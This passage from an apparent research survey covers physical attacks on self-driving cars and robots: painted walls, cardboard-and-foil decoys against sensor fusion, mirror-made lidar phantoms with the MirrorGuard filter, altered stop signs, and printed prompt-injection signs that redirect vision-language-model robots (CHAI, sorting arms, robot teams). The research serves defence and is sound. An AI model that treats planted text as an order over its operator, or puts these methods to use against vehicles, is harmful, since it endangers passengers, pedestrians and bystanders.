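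The comparison with the Lexus has a similar limit, because Rober changed the whole car and its software along with the sensor and so could not isolate the effect of lidar. The conclusion is still fairly safe here, because a lidar pulse bounces off foam whatever is painted on it.

### The same test with newer software

Later that month another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test on a closed course with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system, which still requires human supervision. Dnistran (2025) reports the results for two vehicles in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*.

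| | Model Y | Cybertruck |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and cameras | Hardware 3 | Hardware 4 |
| Software | FSD 12.5.4.2 | FSD 13 |
| Result | Did not react; the driver braked every time | Stopped by itself every time |

The wall appeared on the Cybertruck's screen well before the truck reached it. Paul said he never felt the truck was going to hit the wall, according to Futurism.

The Cybertruck detected the painted wall without lidar, which shows that cameras can be enough and is consistent with the geometry above. The improvement most likely came from Hardware 4's more detailed cameras and FSD 13's ability to process their images at full resolution, which make small shifts and edges easier to measure.

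But Paul's test does not establish this, because several things differed between the vehicles. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* mentions complaints that the Cybertruck ran in different light. Camera height could also matter, because a printed road lines up with the real one from only one height. For a camera 20 cm higher, the printed horizon on a wall 20 m away would be 10 pixels too low. The Cybertruck is the taller vehicle, so the picture may have been easier for it to detect. The software might also have recognised an edge of the wall or the lorry that held it up, without working out that the road in the picture was flat. Running both vehicles in the same light, with a picture adjusted to each one's camera height, would have removed the first two doubts.

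Neither wall video covers version 14 of Tesla's software or the company's driverless taxis. CleanTechnica's *What Tesla “Full Self Driving” V14 Still Can’t Do* (2026) describes owners who had been using version 14 for months by the summer of 2026. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that version 14.3 went to cars with Hardware 4 and that Tesla renamed Autopilot "Self-Driving" on its screens. The newer software probably kept the abilities version 13 had, but a few runs at one wall in good weather cannot show how often it fails. Hardware 3 is also still common. Futurism estimated in 2025 that hundreds of thousands of cars might have it.

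The test matters because ordinary surfaces can cause a similar error, even though a printed road across a real one is very unlikely outside a video. The side of a pale lorry against a bright sky, for example, is also hard for a camera to recognise as an obstacle, and Hawkins notes that Autopilot was known to have difficulty detecting trailers crossing its path.

### Dummies, and what a cutout changes

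Rober's other tests used a child-sized dummy. Both cars stopped for it in clear conditions. In fog and heavy rain, only the Lexus stopped, according to Grigonis's *How ironic*. *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails*, from the Tesla-friendly website Tesla Oracle, reports that the Tesla passed three of six tests and the Lexus passed all six. The Tesla failed the fog, rain and wall tests.

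Automatic braking had struggled in poor visibility for years. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, tested 23 vehicles with a pedestrian dummy. Nineteen earned top marks by day, but only 12 did at night (Fortune, 2022). *Tesla owner puts FSD to the ultimate test by simulating pedestrians* (Fan, 2025) describes 14 tests that an owner ran on FSD with Hardware 4. The tests used dummies, "slow down" signs and the owner's son, with a foot kept on the brake, and the results were mixed. One owner's home experiment is weak statistical evidence, but it suggests that Hardware 4 had not eliminated the problem.

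In all these tests, a car passes if it stops for a dummy. This does not count as a false stop, because the dummy represents a person the car must not hit. A car trained to recognise dummies and drive through them would rightly fail.

A life-size cardboard cutout of a pedestrian belongs with the dummies rather than the projections, because it is a solid object standing in the road. Stopping for it is correct until the robot has determined that the cutout is light and that nobody is behind it.

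| What the camera detects | What is really there | Right response | Does accurate distance correct the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person projected on the road | Bare road | Drive on | Yes |
| A person in an advertisement on a bus | A bus | Keep clear of the bus | Yes |
| An open road printed on a wall | A wall | Stop | Yes |
| A life-size cardboard person in the road | A light board, perhaps with somebody behind it | Stop or go round | No |

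An accurate distance measurement resolves the first three cases if the planner gives it priority over the camera's label. Mirrors are an exception because they can also mislead lidar. For the cutout, a perfect lidar confirms that an object 1.7 m tall stands 20 m ahead, which increases the robot's confidence that it should stop.

The robot doesn't know what the object is made of or what it hides. Lidar can help a little with the first, because its points on a cutout all lie in one plane, whereas a person's face, chest and knees are at slightly different distances. But a person could still be behind a flat surface, since people carry boards, mattresses and large placards across streets. With the costs assumed earlier, the robot would have to be about 99.999% sure that nobody was there before it drove into the cardboard.

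That certainty is hard to reach from the front. If somebody 40 cm wide stands half a metre behind a board half a metre wide, a camera 5 m in front of the board and a metre to one side would have only about 2.5 cm of that person in view. The robot would have to get much closer or move further to the side.

Driving round the cutout is usually better. The robot doesn't have to work out whether the figure is cardboard, and if it goes slowly it can see behind the board as it passes. If there is no room to pass, somebody has to come and move the cutout, because it blocks the lane as a box would.

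The reverse case, a person who looks like a harmless object, appears in *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The US military's research agency, DARPA, built a robot to detect people approaching a squad and trained it for six days on Marines walking around in front of it. The Marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. According to Business Insider, two somersaulted for 300 metres, another held a stripped fir tree in front of him, and two crept up under a cardboard box. Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that the robot detected none of the eight Marines, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. The robot had learned what people look like when they walk, and these people looked like nothing in its training data, a problem researchers call distributional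 shift. The story is a second-hand anecdote with no published error rate, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. A driving robot looks for solid objects of any kind as well as people, a safeguard the DARPA robot apparently lacked. It would probably have detected the box, but if its planner had then classed the box as empty cardboard, worth at most $200 of damage, it could have driven over the two Marines underneath.

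## Painted cardboard, foil and mirrors against vehicles that also carry lidar

Lidar exposes most flat pictures, but cheap decoys can still fool cars that carry it. Researchers have used cardboard and foil to hide a car from lidar, camera and radar at the same time, and about $60 worth of mirrors to make a lidar detect a car that wasn't there.

### Cardboard and foil against three sensors

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhu, Miao and colleagues tried to hide one car from another that carried a camera, lidar and radar. They used pieces of cardboard much smaller than a car, each with metal foil and a colour print on it.

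Each material disturbs a different sensor. The print is an adversarial pattern aimed at the camera. The foil affects radar, because smooth metal can reflect radio waves to the side, as a mirror does with light, instead of back to the sensor. The echo from the car behind it then becomes too weak for the software to register. The cardboard returns some lidar pulses and blocks others, which is enough to distort the shape that the lidar's model uses to recognize objects.

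The researchers drove a Lincoln test car towards a black Honda. Without the objects, the lidar software detected the Honda in 97% of the recorded frames, the camera software in 99% and the radar in all of them. When small drones held two of the objects in place, the rates fell to 4% for the lidar, 7% for the camera and zero for the radar. In 90% of the frames, none of the three detected the Honda. A version that needed no drones hid it about as well.

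Zhu and colleagues passed the detections from these tests to the planner in Baidu's Apollo, which was not driving the Lincoln, to find out what it would have done. Without the objects, Apollo would have stopped 8 m short of the Honda, but with them it would have hit the Honda in both scenes they tried.

The lidar and camera software occasionally detected the Honda at close range, but too rarely to help. Filters that prevent false stops also made the car easier to hide. Apollo and Autoware accept an object only after several detections within a short time, and radar software discards weak echoes because trees and lamp posts produce so many of them.

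The 90% figure comes from only two scenes, at speeds of up to 20 mph (32 km/h). Successive frames of one approach resemble each other, so the 351 frames recorded during the attack amount to far fewer independent tests. The camera and lidar models date from 2018 and 2019. Zhu and colleagues counted the Honda as detected only when a sensor's software reported it as an object. Most of its bodywork was uncovered and would still have returned lidar pulses, so a planner designed not to drive into any cluster of solid points, recognised or not, might have stopped.

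### Cheap materials, expensive calculation

The cardboard and foil are cheap, but the attack also depends on a calculation that few people could do. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who fully knows the car's perception software, picks the road in advance and computes the objects for that spot. They measured how much the calculation matters by digitally adding the objects to 100 recorded street scenes. The table gives the share of scenes in which each sensor's software still detected the target car.

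| Object | Lidar | Camera | Radar | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier 3D-printed object | 51% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Cardboard and foil, placed at random | 93% | 45% | 88% | 99% |
| Cardboard and foil, fully computed | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% |

Randomly placed cardboard hid the car in only 1% of scenes, compared with 94% for the computed version. Someone who copied the idea from a video would therefore almost certainly fail.

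The 3D-printed object comes from earlier research on cars with a camera and lidar. It made the camera software fail almost completely and the lidar software fail half the time, but it did not affect the radar, which detected the car in every scene. The radar therefore made up for the other sensors' failures, as engineers expect in a system that combines sensors.

### Why three sensors can fail together

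Engineers fit several sensors in the expectation that they will rarely fail at the same moment. In the Lincoln's undisturbed runs, the lidar software missed the Honda in 3% of frames and the camera software in 1%. If those misses had nothing to do with each other, both would occur together in

0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003

of frames, or three in 10,000, and the radar would still be there to catch those. With the cardboard in place, the same multiplication gives

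0.96 × 0.93 × 1.00 = 0.89

which is close to the 90% that Zhu and colleagues measured. The arithmetic is still right, but one object has raised all three miss rates at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Two backup generators offer little protection if both stand in the same basement and the basement floods.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, had already exploited this weakness with two sensors. Apollo and Autoware combined camera and lidar detections according to fixed rules about matching and priority. Cao and colleagues designed an object to be missing from both sets of detections, so that no rule for combining them could recover it.

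Some fusion software is easier to defeat because it relies mostly on one sensor. In a "cascaded" design, one sensor's software proposes where objects might be, and the other sensors' software examines only those places, so it doesn't check for a car that the first sensor missed. Zhu and colleagues disturbed one sensor at a time and measured the effect on the final result. In RRPN, a cascaded model that uses radar first and then a camera, radar accounted for 99% of the effect. In BEVFusion, which merges camera and lidar data at an earlier stage, lidar accounted for 81%.

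By contrast, WBFusion merges the sensors' detections only after each sensor's software has produced its own, and the three sensors mattered almost equally (lidar 37%, camera 35%, radar 28%). An attacker has to disturb all three to defeat it reliably. A car with three kinds of sensor can therefore be little safer against decoys than a car with one, depending on how its software combines them.

Fooling one sensor can be enough to mislead a vehicle, even if that sensor has less influence than the others. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked learned camera-lidar models through the camera alone, because it is cheaper to fool. It is hard to judge how far such results apply to commercial cars, because companies do not publish their fusion software and only a few of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed examine fusion.

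A camera and a lidar can also both show an object that is not there. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, and the software accepted 85.5% of them. Producing such data on a street, however, would take two synchronised electronic devices rather than cardboard.

### A true time and a false place

A mirror can produce a phantom in lidar data with no electronics and no knowledge of the car's software. A lidar converts each pulse's travel time into a distance with the formula

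distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

on the assumption that the pulse went straight out and straight back. Suppose a pulse instead hits a mirror 6 m away, continues to a parked car 5 m from the mirror and returns by the same route. It has travelled 2 × (6 + 5) = 22 m, which takes about 73 nanoseconds. The lidar measures that time correctly and places an object 11 m away in the direction of the mirror, 5 m behind the glass, where there may be nothing but empty road.

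A bathroom mirror creates the same illusion by making the room appear to continue behind the wall, but people recognise the mirror and know that the room behind it isn't real. A lidar records only the direction, distance and brightness of each return, and driving software normally treats each return as a real surface.

Reflection can also hide an object from lidar. Pulses that hit a mirror standing in front of a cone never reach the cone. Many of them bounce off the mirror to another surface and back, so the lidar data contain no suspicious gap where the cone should be.

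Older defences against false lidar data do not help much against mirrors, because they were designed for attacks in which somebody fires a laser at the sensor. Those attacks leave traces, such as pulses that the lidar did not send or objects that cast no "shadow" in the data. A mirror returns the lidar's own pulses, and the lidar measures their travel time correctly.

### A car that braked for its own reflection

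In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects in a closed car park. They used a Kia Soul that had a lidar on its roof and ran the Autoware driving software.

In the phantom tests, the mirror stood beside a turn and reflected the lidar's pulses onto the side of the Kia, so the phantom was a copy of the car that detected it. With a small area of mirror, Autoware reported an "unknown" object. With larger areas, it reported a car, with 65% and then 74% confidence. Either result could stop the Kia, because Autoware's planner stops for anything solid in its path.

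Yahia and colleagues then let Autoware drive the car at 8 km/h, with a person on board to take over in an emergency. The car stopped for the phantom at each of the three mirror settings they tried, either before the turn or in the middle of it. When the phantom appeared late and close, the car braked very hard. Stopping was the correct response to the data the planner received. They report that the car stopped in every successful attack, but they don't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown.

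In the removal tests, a mirror stood between the car and a 50 cm traffic cone. The cone disappeared from the lidar data in every run, and Autoware's map of the surroundings marked its place as free. This is potentially the more dangerous result, but the car was stationary throughout. The view past a mirror changes as a car approaches, so the tests do not show whether a moving car would drive into the cone.

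All the tests took place in clear, dry weather with one family of lidar. Autoware's detector used only lidar data in these tests, so the results show that lidar can fail, but not that a car that also uses cameras would fail in the same way.

### Would a camera expose the phantom?

A camera would show empty road where the lidar detects the phantom, so a car could compare the two sensors and distrust the lidar. Yahia and colleagues explain that this defence is hard to apply because cameras regularly miss real objects that lidar detects, such as a dark obstacle at night. A car that ignored every object without a matching camera image would ignore those too.

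With the low stopping threshold described earlier, a camera image showing no obstacle would also have to be extremely reliable to outweigh a lidar object that looks solid. A cautious car with both sensors may therefore still brake for a false lidar object created by a mirror.

Yahia and colleagues also tried a thermal camera, which records heat. It showed nothing warm or cold where the phantom appeared, and the mirror in front of the cone showed up as a cool rectangle against warm asphalt. But hot weather can erase such contrasts, rain and dirt can cover the lens, and fleet operators would have to buy another sensor for every car.

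They mention adding a second lidar at another position as future work, but this would not always help. The mirror image of a parked car stays in one place wherever it is viewed from, so two lidars whose pulses both hit the mirror will detect the phantom car at the same position. The second lidar exposes the phantom only if its line to that position misses the mirror, because its pulses then pass through the place where the car appears to be.

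### MirrorGuard

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, November 2026) presented a filter that removes phantom returns from lidar data without an extra sensor. Because it does this before any other software uses the data, the same filter can protect different detectors and planners. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on the mirror study.

The filter relies on three physical facts about a reflection in a flat mirror:

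- The straight line from the lidar to a phantom point has to pass through the mirror.
- A mirror is opaque, so a point that appears behind it cannot be a real object that the lidar measured directly.
- Light loses strength at each reflection, and a phantom's light reflects off the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back.

If the mirror reflects a fraction ρ of the light, the strength of the return is multiplied by ρ². A mirror that reflects 90% keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the return. The recorded phantoms were only 14 to 17% as bright as other surfaces at the same distance. Most of this loss is too large to blame on a good mirror and probably comes from the reflected car, because bodywork often sends little light back to a lidar.

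The filter works in three steps. First, it searches each scan for flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors and for groups of points that appear to lie behind them. It then follows each suspicious group over several scans, checking whether the points lie behind an opaque surface and whether they are unusually dark. Finally, if the checks confirm that a group is a phantom, the filter deletes its points and their neighbours and passes on the rest.

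A car cannot delay all its lidar data by half a second for confirmation, so MirrorGuard holds back only the points in suspicious directions, about 5% of a scan, and releases the rest at once. In simulated drives, ordinary points reached Autoware 0.13 seconds after the scan and the held ones after 0.73 seconds. If a real object lay in one of the suspicious directions, a car at 20 km/h would travel 4.1 m between the scan and the planner receiving the object's points.

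### How well the filter works

Bouferroum and colleagues tested the filter on nine recordings from the original mirror experiments. A person had labelled each phantom point by hand.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Phantom car's points removed | 96.31% |
| Removed points that were reflections | 98.30% |
| Other points left in place | 99.99% of 22.9 million |
| Average computing time per scan | 59 ms |

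The lidar completes a scan every 100 milliseconds. On a server processor without a graphics chip, the filter finished within that time for 98.9% of scans.

In the three recordings with the largest mirror, filtering reduced the number of scans with a phantom in or very near the car's path from 41 of 85 to one. It also removed few real objects. Autoware's detector found 3,296 in the unfiltered data and 3,275 of them after filtering, a loss of 0.6%.

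Bouferroum and colleagues then had Autoware drive a simulated car past a mirror. Without the filter, the car stopped in all 20 drives. When another car followed, it hit the Autoware car in all five drives. With the filter, the Autoware car never stopped and the following car never hit it. Each false stop lasted less than two seconds because the phantom shrank as the car got closer. Such a mirror is therefore a poor way to strand a robotaxi, unlike the boxes that froze Autoware for half an hour, and the main danger is a rear-end collision.

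Tests against learned filters support MirrorGuard's use of physics instead of training data. LMNet, the best of five neural networks and other learned models, removed 98.4% of the phantom's points when its training data included similar mirror settings, but only half when the settings were outside its training range. MirrorGuard removed 96.6% on those out-of-range recordings.

There is much less evidence from ordinary streets. The nine recordings come from one site with one lidar. Bouferroum and colleagues also ran the filter on two public recordings of city driving without an attack, and it removed none of the points that belonged to objects in the car's path. But those recordings contain 459 scans, less than a minute of driving at ten scans a second. Cities are full of glass façades, and wet roads also reflect, so a fleet would drive past more reflective surfaces in an hour than all the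 filter's tests included. Bouferroum and colleagues list both as an open question.

### An attacker who knows the filter

Bouferroum and colleagues published the filter's settings, so they also tested it against an attacker who knows them. The obvious target is the darkness check, because an attacker can choose what the mirror reflects. Reflecting a white car did not help, because its phantom was as dark to the lidar as the others, so the researchers brightened the phantom artificially. With the phantom at about twice its recorded brightness, the filter still removed 89.3% of the phantom's points in the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation, and the simulated car did not stop in any of ten drives.

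A company worried about brighter phantoms could switch off the darkness check and rely on geometry and persistence alone. The filter then removes 89.2% of the points in the real recordings however bright the phantom is, but it does worse against ordinary phantoms.

More worryingly, an attacker could make a phantom appear beside a real pedestrian so that the filter deletes both. In simulation, the filter removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's lidar points and 1.2% of a car's. A detector would probably still recognise a person with 93% of the points left, but the researchers designed the simulated scenes themselves, and an attacker might find one where the filter removes more.

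The filter is also less reliable at higher speeds, because it normally needs a phantom to appear in at least four scans and a fast car may pass the mirror before then. In some simulated drives at 35 km/h, the phantom appeared in only three scans and the filter missed it. But Autoware's own requirement for repeated detections largely screened out such brief phantoms.

### Objects that the filter cannot bring back

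MirrorGuard handles only phantoms created by a single reflection off a flat, stationary mirror. The three facts it relies on still hold in part for curved mirrors, but the filter's geometry does not account for how a curved surface changes the image's size and position. The tests also left out moving mirrors, second reflections off other surfaces, and the effects of rain, fog and darkness.

MirrorGuard's largest omission is that it can't recover an obstacle hidden behind a mirror. Its filter works by deleting points, and a cone behind a mirror leaves no points to restore. Deleting the reflected points would at best replace a false reading of open road with a gap in the data. The planner would then need a rule for treating that gap as a possible obstacle, which MirrorGuard doesn't provide.

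Retraining offers partial protection against the cardboard and foil. Zhu and colleagues searched their training data for the places around a car where an added object most disturbed the recognition software. They then retrained the software with a penalty for being too sensitive to objects there. The retrained software still detected every car when nobody interfered. Under attack, it missed the car in about 50% of scenes, compared with 94% before retraining, even with lidar, camera and radar all working.

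## Altered and written signs that a robot obeys

The print that helped hide a Honda from a test car comes from a line of research made famous by a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed black and white stickers that made a recognition model label the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The stickers worked in every photograph from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car. Schneier on Security's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017) presented this as a way to confuse self-driving cars, and a reader objected that the researchers had only fooled a classifier they had built themselves. The objection was fair, because a car needs a detector that can find the sign in a whole street scene, and the classifier only had to label images that Eykholt and colleagues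 had cropped by hand to show little except the sign. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the same pictures and videos, and both recognised the altered signs about as well as real ones. Eykholt and colleagues then reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector too.

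A pattern that fools a detector may not fool a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading brands in the United States against published methods for hiding signs. The pattern had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method, and worked every time in the other two.

One likely reason is that the cars store a sign's type and position from the moment they detect it until they have passed it. A pattern meant to hide a stop sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are 20 such moments and the pattern has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the probability that it hides the sign throughout is only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. A false sign needs to be detected only once, so even with a 10% chance at each of the 20 moments, its probability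 of success is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Successive video frames are not really independent, but the memory that helps a car avoid missing real signs still makes it easier to stop with a false one.

### Why written words can act as an order

Conventional sign recognition chooses from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "25 mph limit". A board with a sentence on it matches nothing on the list and has no effect. A robot steered by a vision-language model is different, because the model can read the sentence. Its operation can be written as

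y = f(p, I)

where p is the operator's written instructions, I is the camera image and y is the model's answer in text, which other software turns into movement. The model converts both p and I into the same kind of internal numbers before it computes y. Words on a board thus end up alongside the operator's words, and nothing in the calculation reliably marks them as having less authority.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text where a model will read it, and the model treats it as an instruction. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that a poster can be harmless to a classical robot but dangerous to one that reads. Like a traffic cone, a written sign carries no proof of who put it there. The sign can do more than close a road, because it can name any action the robot is able to perform.

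Waymo's taxis are the clearest example of robots in public service that carry a large vision–language model, though Waymo said in 2026 that the model only supplies hints. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes such models as mostly auxiliary in cars. A hint can still influence a driving decision, such as turning away from a burning vehicle. A false sign could perhaps cause a needless detour in the same way, but the experiments below gave the model much more control than Waymo does.

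### CHAI: four robots and a sign

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested written signs in four settings:

- **Drone landing.** A drone in an emergency has to choose the safer of two roofs, and the sign is on the dangerous one.
- **Driving.** A system called DriveLM answers questions about pictures from six car cameras and then picks a manoeuvre. The sign is meant to make it pick a dangerous one, such as driving on while people are crossing.
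- **Aerial tracking.** A drone system called CloudTrack has to find a particular police car, and the sign is on a civilian car.
- **A real robotic vehicle.** A small robot has to decide whether to drive on while another vehicle blocks its way.

The researchers inserted the signs digitally into simulated scenes or street photographs in the first three settings, and printed them on paper for the robotic vehicle. They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5, whose weights anyone can download.

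To produce the signs, the researchers had another language model suggest short phrases, tested these on the target model and fed the results back. An automated search then varied wording and colours together and kept the combinations that worked across many images. This method assumes the attacker can query the same model beforehand and knows the robot's task and standing instructions. An improvised sign can easily fail. In two examples, GPT-4o kept the car waiting for pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to proceed.

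The table shows the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim. The first three rows use images that were not used in the search.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
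| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL looks more resistant, partly because it made more mistakes without a sign. In driving, it already gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases with no sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better reading, which would mean that a model that reads more accurately can be easier to misdirect.

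For the physical test, the researchers photographed the scene with the robot's own camera, changing the light and the positions of the obstacle and the sign. They recorded the command that the model gave for each photograph, so the rates measure wrong commands rather than collisions. In a separate flight simulator test, the drone carried out its landing. It always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with a sign.

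In one case with the robotic vehicle, GPT-4o's written explanation described the obstacle and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but the model still chose to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. The model had perceived the obstacle but gave too much weight to the sign's words, so a sharper camera would not correct the error. In another example, GPT-4o recommended stopping at a real stop sign, but recommended a turn once the researchers added their own sign to the scene.

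Wording mattered more than appearance in most of the tests. The landing attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 6.3% of cases with optimised colours but poorly chosen words, 25.5% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.8% with both optimised. A conventional adversarial pattern did worse, succeeding in 10% of landing images when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% when it covered 64%, but the comparison is rough because that test targeted a third model.

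The image collections contain little more than a hundred pictures in total, and GPT-4o is several generations old. Newer models may behave differently, but *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested models for wearable devices on 600 images, found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more robust to text in the scene. Requests for directions were among the easiest to manipulate.

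### Notices for robot arms and robot teams

Several studies from 2026 measured the same weakness in other robots, with attack success rates from 5% to 98%. Much of this spread comes from how the text reached the model.

Ling and colleagues used printed text that worked without the attacker knowing what the user had asked the robot to do. Across ten models, it succeeded in 70 to 98% of simulated trials, depending on the task and model, and in more than 80% of tests with a camera on a real ground vehicle.

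Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, found much lower rates than CHAI for a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables into baskets. They put 20 different printed notes on the table, photographed the scene from above and asked three models for a plan. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless greeting in the same place never had this effect. The arm did not move in these trials. Nobody had optimised the notes for a particular model, which may explain the lower rates.

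The models' explanations allowed the researchers to split each rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ chance that the explanation mentions the note × chance that the model then follows it

For GPT-4o this gives 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27, and for Qwen 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05. Qwen mentioned the notes somewhat less often, but the larger difference is that it usually rejected those it mentioned. A developer can therefore make a model more resistant to false notices without stopping it from reading text. Giving clearer orders did not help. GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the operator's command spelled out the whole sorting rule, apparently because a note could then be worded as a replacement for that rule.

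*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) inserted the notice's text directly into the list of observations that a language model received about a simulated kitchen. The reported rates are an upper bound for this system, because a real robot reading the notice through a camera would sometimes misread or overlook it. How much the rates overstate the notice's effect depends on the model. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that typed text was about five times as effective as text in an image against GPT-4o, about twice as effective against Anthropic's Claude, and about equally effective against Qwen3-VL and Mistral.

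The kitchen study also found a danger specific to robot teams. One call to the language model chose the actions of all the robots, so a notice in one robot's observations could influence the others. When the notice appeared only to the first robot listed in the prompt, its teammate carried out harmful actions in all five runs. When it appeared only to the second, the first was never affected. In teams of three, a notice shown to the first robot again affected the others, while one shown to the last affected neither teammate, so the order of the list seems to matter. In 13 of 30 runs with two or more robots, the team completed both its proper task and the harmful one, so an operator who checked only whether the proper task was finished would have missed the harmful one.

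Changing a robot's plan does not always change what it does. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, also fed false text straight to the planner, in this case descriptions of objects and their positions. Compared with earlier attacks, this raised success by up to 89% for plans but by at most 44% for the robots' actions, because some plans were physically impossible. This limit gives little protection on a road, where driving forward is nearly always possible.

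### Separating orders from observations

The most direct defence is to stop text in the scene from acting as an order. Samarakoon and colleagues compared three simple ways to do this: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, asking the same model in a fresh call whether the plan followed the original command, and using text-recognition software to paint over all writing before the model received the image. The table shows how often the notes still succeeded.

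| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Painting over text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the defences made the robot worse at ordinary sorting. The perfect score for painting over text comes from 5,400 trials, but these used only 60 different photographs with notes, all taken from above with the note in a standard place. A moving car would have to find writing at a distance, at an angle and in the rain. The instruction to ignore text is easy to add, but it is just more text competing with the note, and in some cases GPT-4o still followed the note every time.

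Nagaraja and colleagues gave each robot in a team its own call to the model, containing only that robot's observations. The number of runs in which the notice affected a teammate fell from three of five to none of five, but the robot that received the notice still followed it.

### Checking the action against other sensors

A second check by the same model can be fooled by the same false note, which is still in the image. An independent check would use measurements that printed text cannot change. *From bits to atoms* recommends treating a language model's output as an untrusted suggestion and keeping it separate from the software that executes safety-critical actions.

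For a ground robot, the simplest check compares the free distance ahead, measured by lidar or another range sensor, with the distance needed to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

A robot commanded to drive at 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², needs 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 m to stop. If the sensor measures an obstacle 1 m ahead, the software blocks the command, regardless of any reasoning in the model's output. This check would have blocked the dangerous command in CHAI's physical test, where a vehicle stood directly in front of the robot. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a more general check that predicts an instruction's outcome and rejects the instruction if that outcome falls outside a region that engineers have verified as safe.

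Neither Burbano and colleagues nor Samarakoon and colleagues measured how many false signs such a check would stop, and it cannot stop all of them. For example, a drone that follows the wrong car hits nothing, so it would need other evidence of the car's identity to detect the mistake, such as a number plate or a position reported by the police.

### What a sign may change

Developers can also limit which decisions text in the scene can affect. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend that nothing else in the prompt be able to change the robot's assigned task. In three of their five runs with separate calls, the shared planner copied harmful steps into the teammate's list of subtasks, but the teammate kept to its original task. However, a notice that presented the harmful action as part of the teammate's own job succeeded in one run out of five, after the real task was finished. The researchers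 suggest ending a robot's session as soon as its work is done.

On a street, a similar rule would let signs make a robot more cautious but never less. A sign could make it slow down, stop or avoid a lane, but could not make it ignore a detected pedestrian or treat a roof as safe. This would prevent the most dangerous results in CHAI. It would not prevent false stops, because a forged closure notice could still make the robot stop.

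The rule would also interfere with some genuine signs. At roadworks, a worker may turn a board to let traffic through, or a detour sign may direct cars on to the opposite side of the road. Both permit something that a car would normally avoid. Burbano and colleagues point to videos of driverless cars struggling with workers who direct traffic, and argue that removing text from the robot's view would make such encounters worse. Accepting orders only from authenticated people can work in a household with a few known members, but not on a public street, where a driver has to obey road workers whom nobody has registered.

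Painting over text is therefore much better suited to a sorting arm than to a taxi. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that even indoors it could prevent a robot from reading warehouse shelves or medicine labels. A car could keep a conventional recogniser, which identifies only a fixed list of standard signs and so cannot pass on arbitrary commands, and hide other writing from the language model. But the car would then ignore a handwritten warning that a bridge is out.

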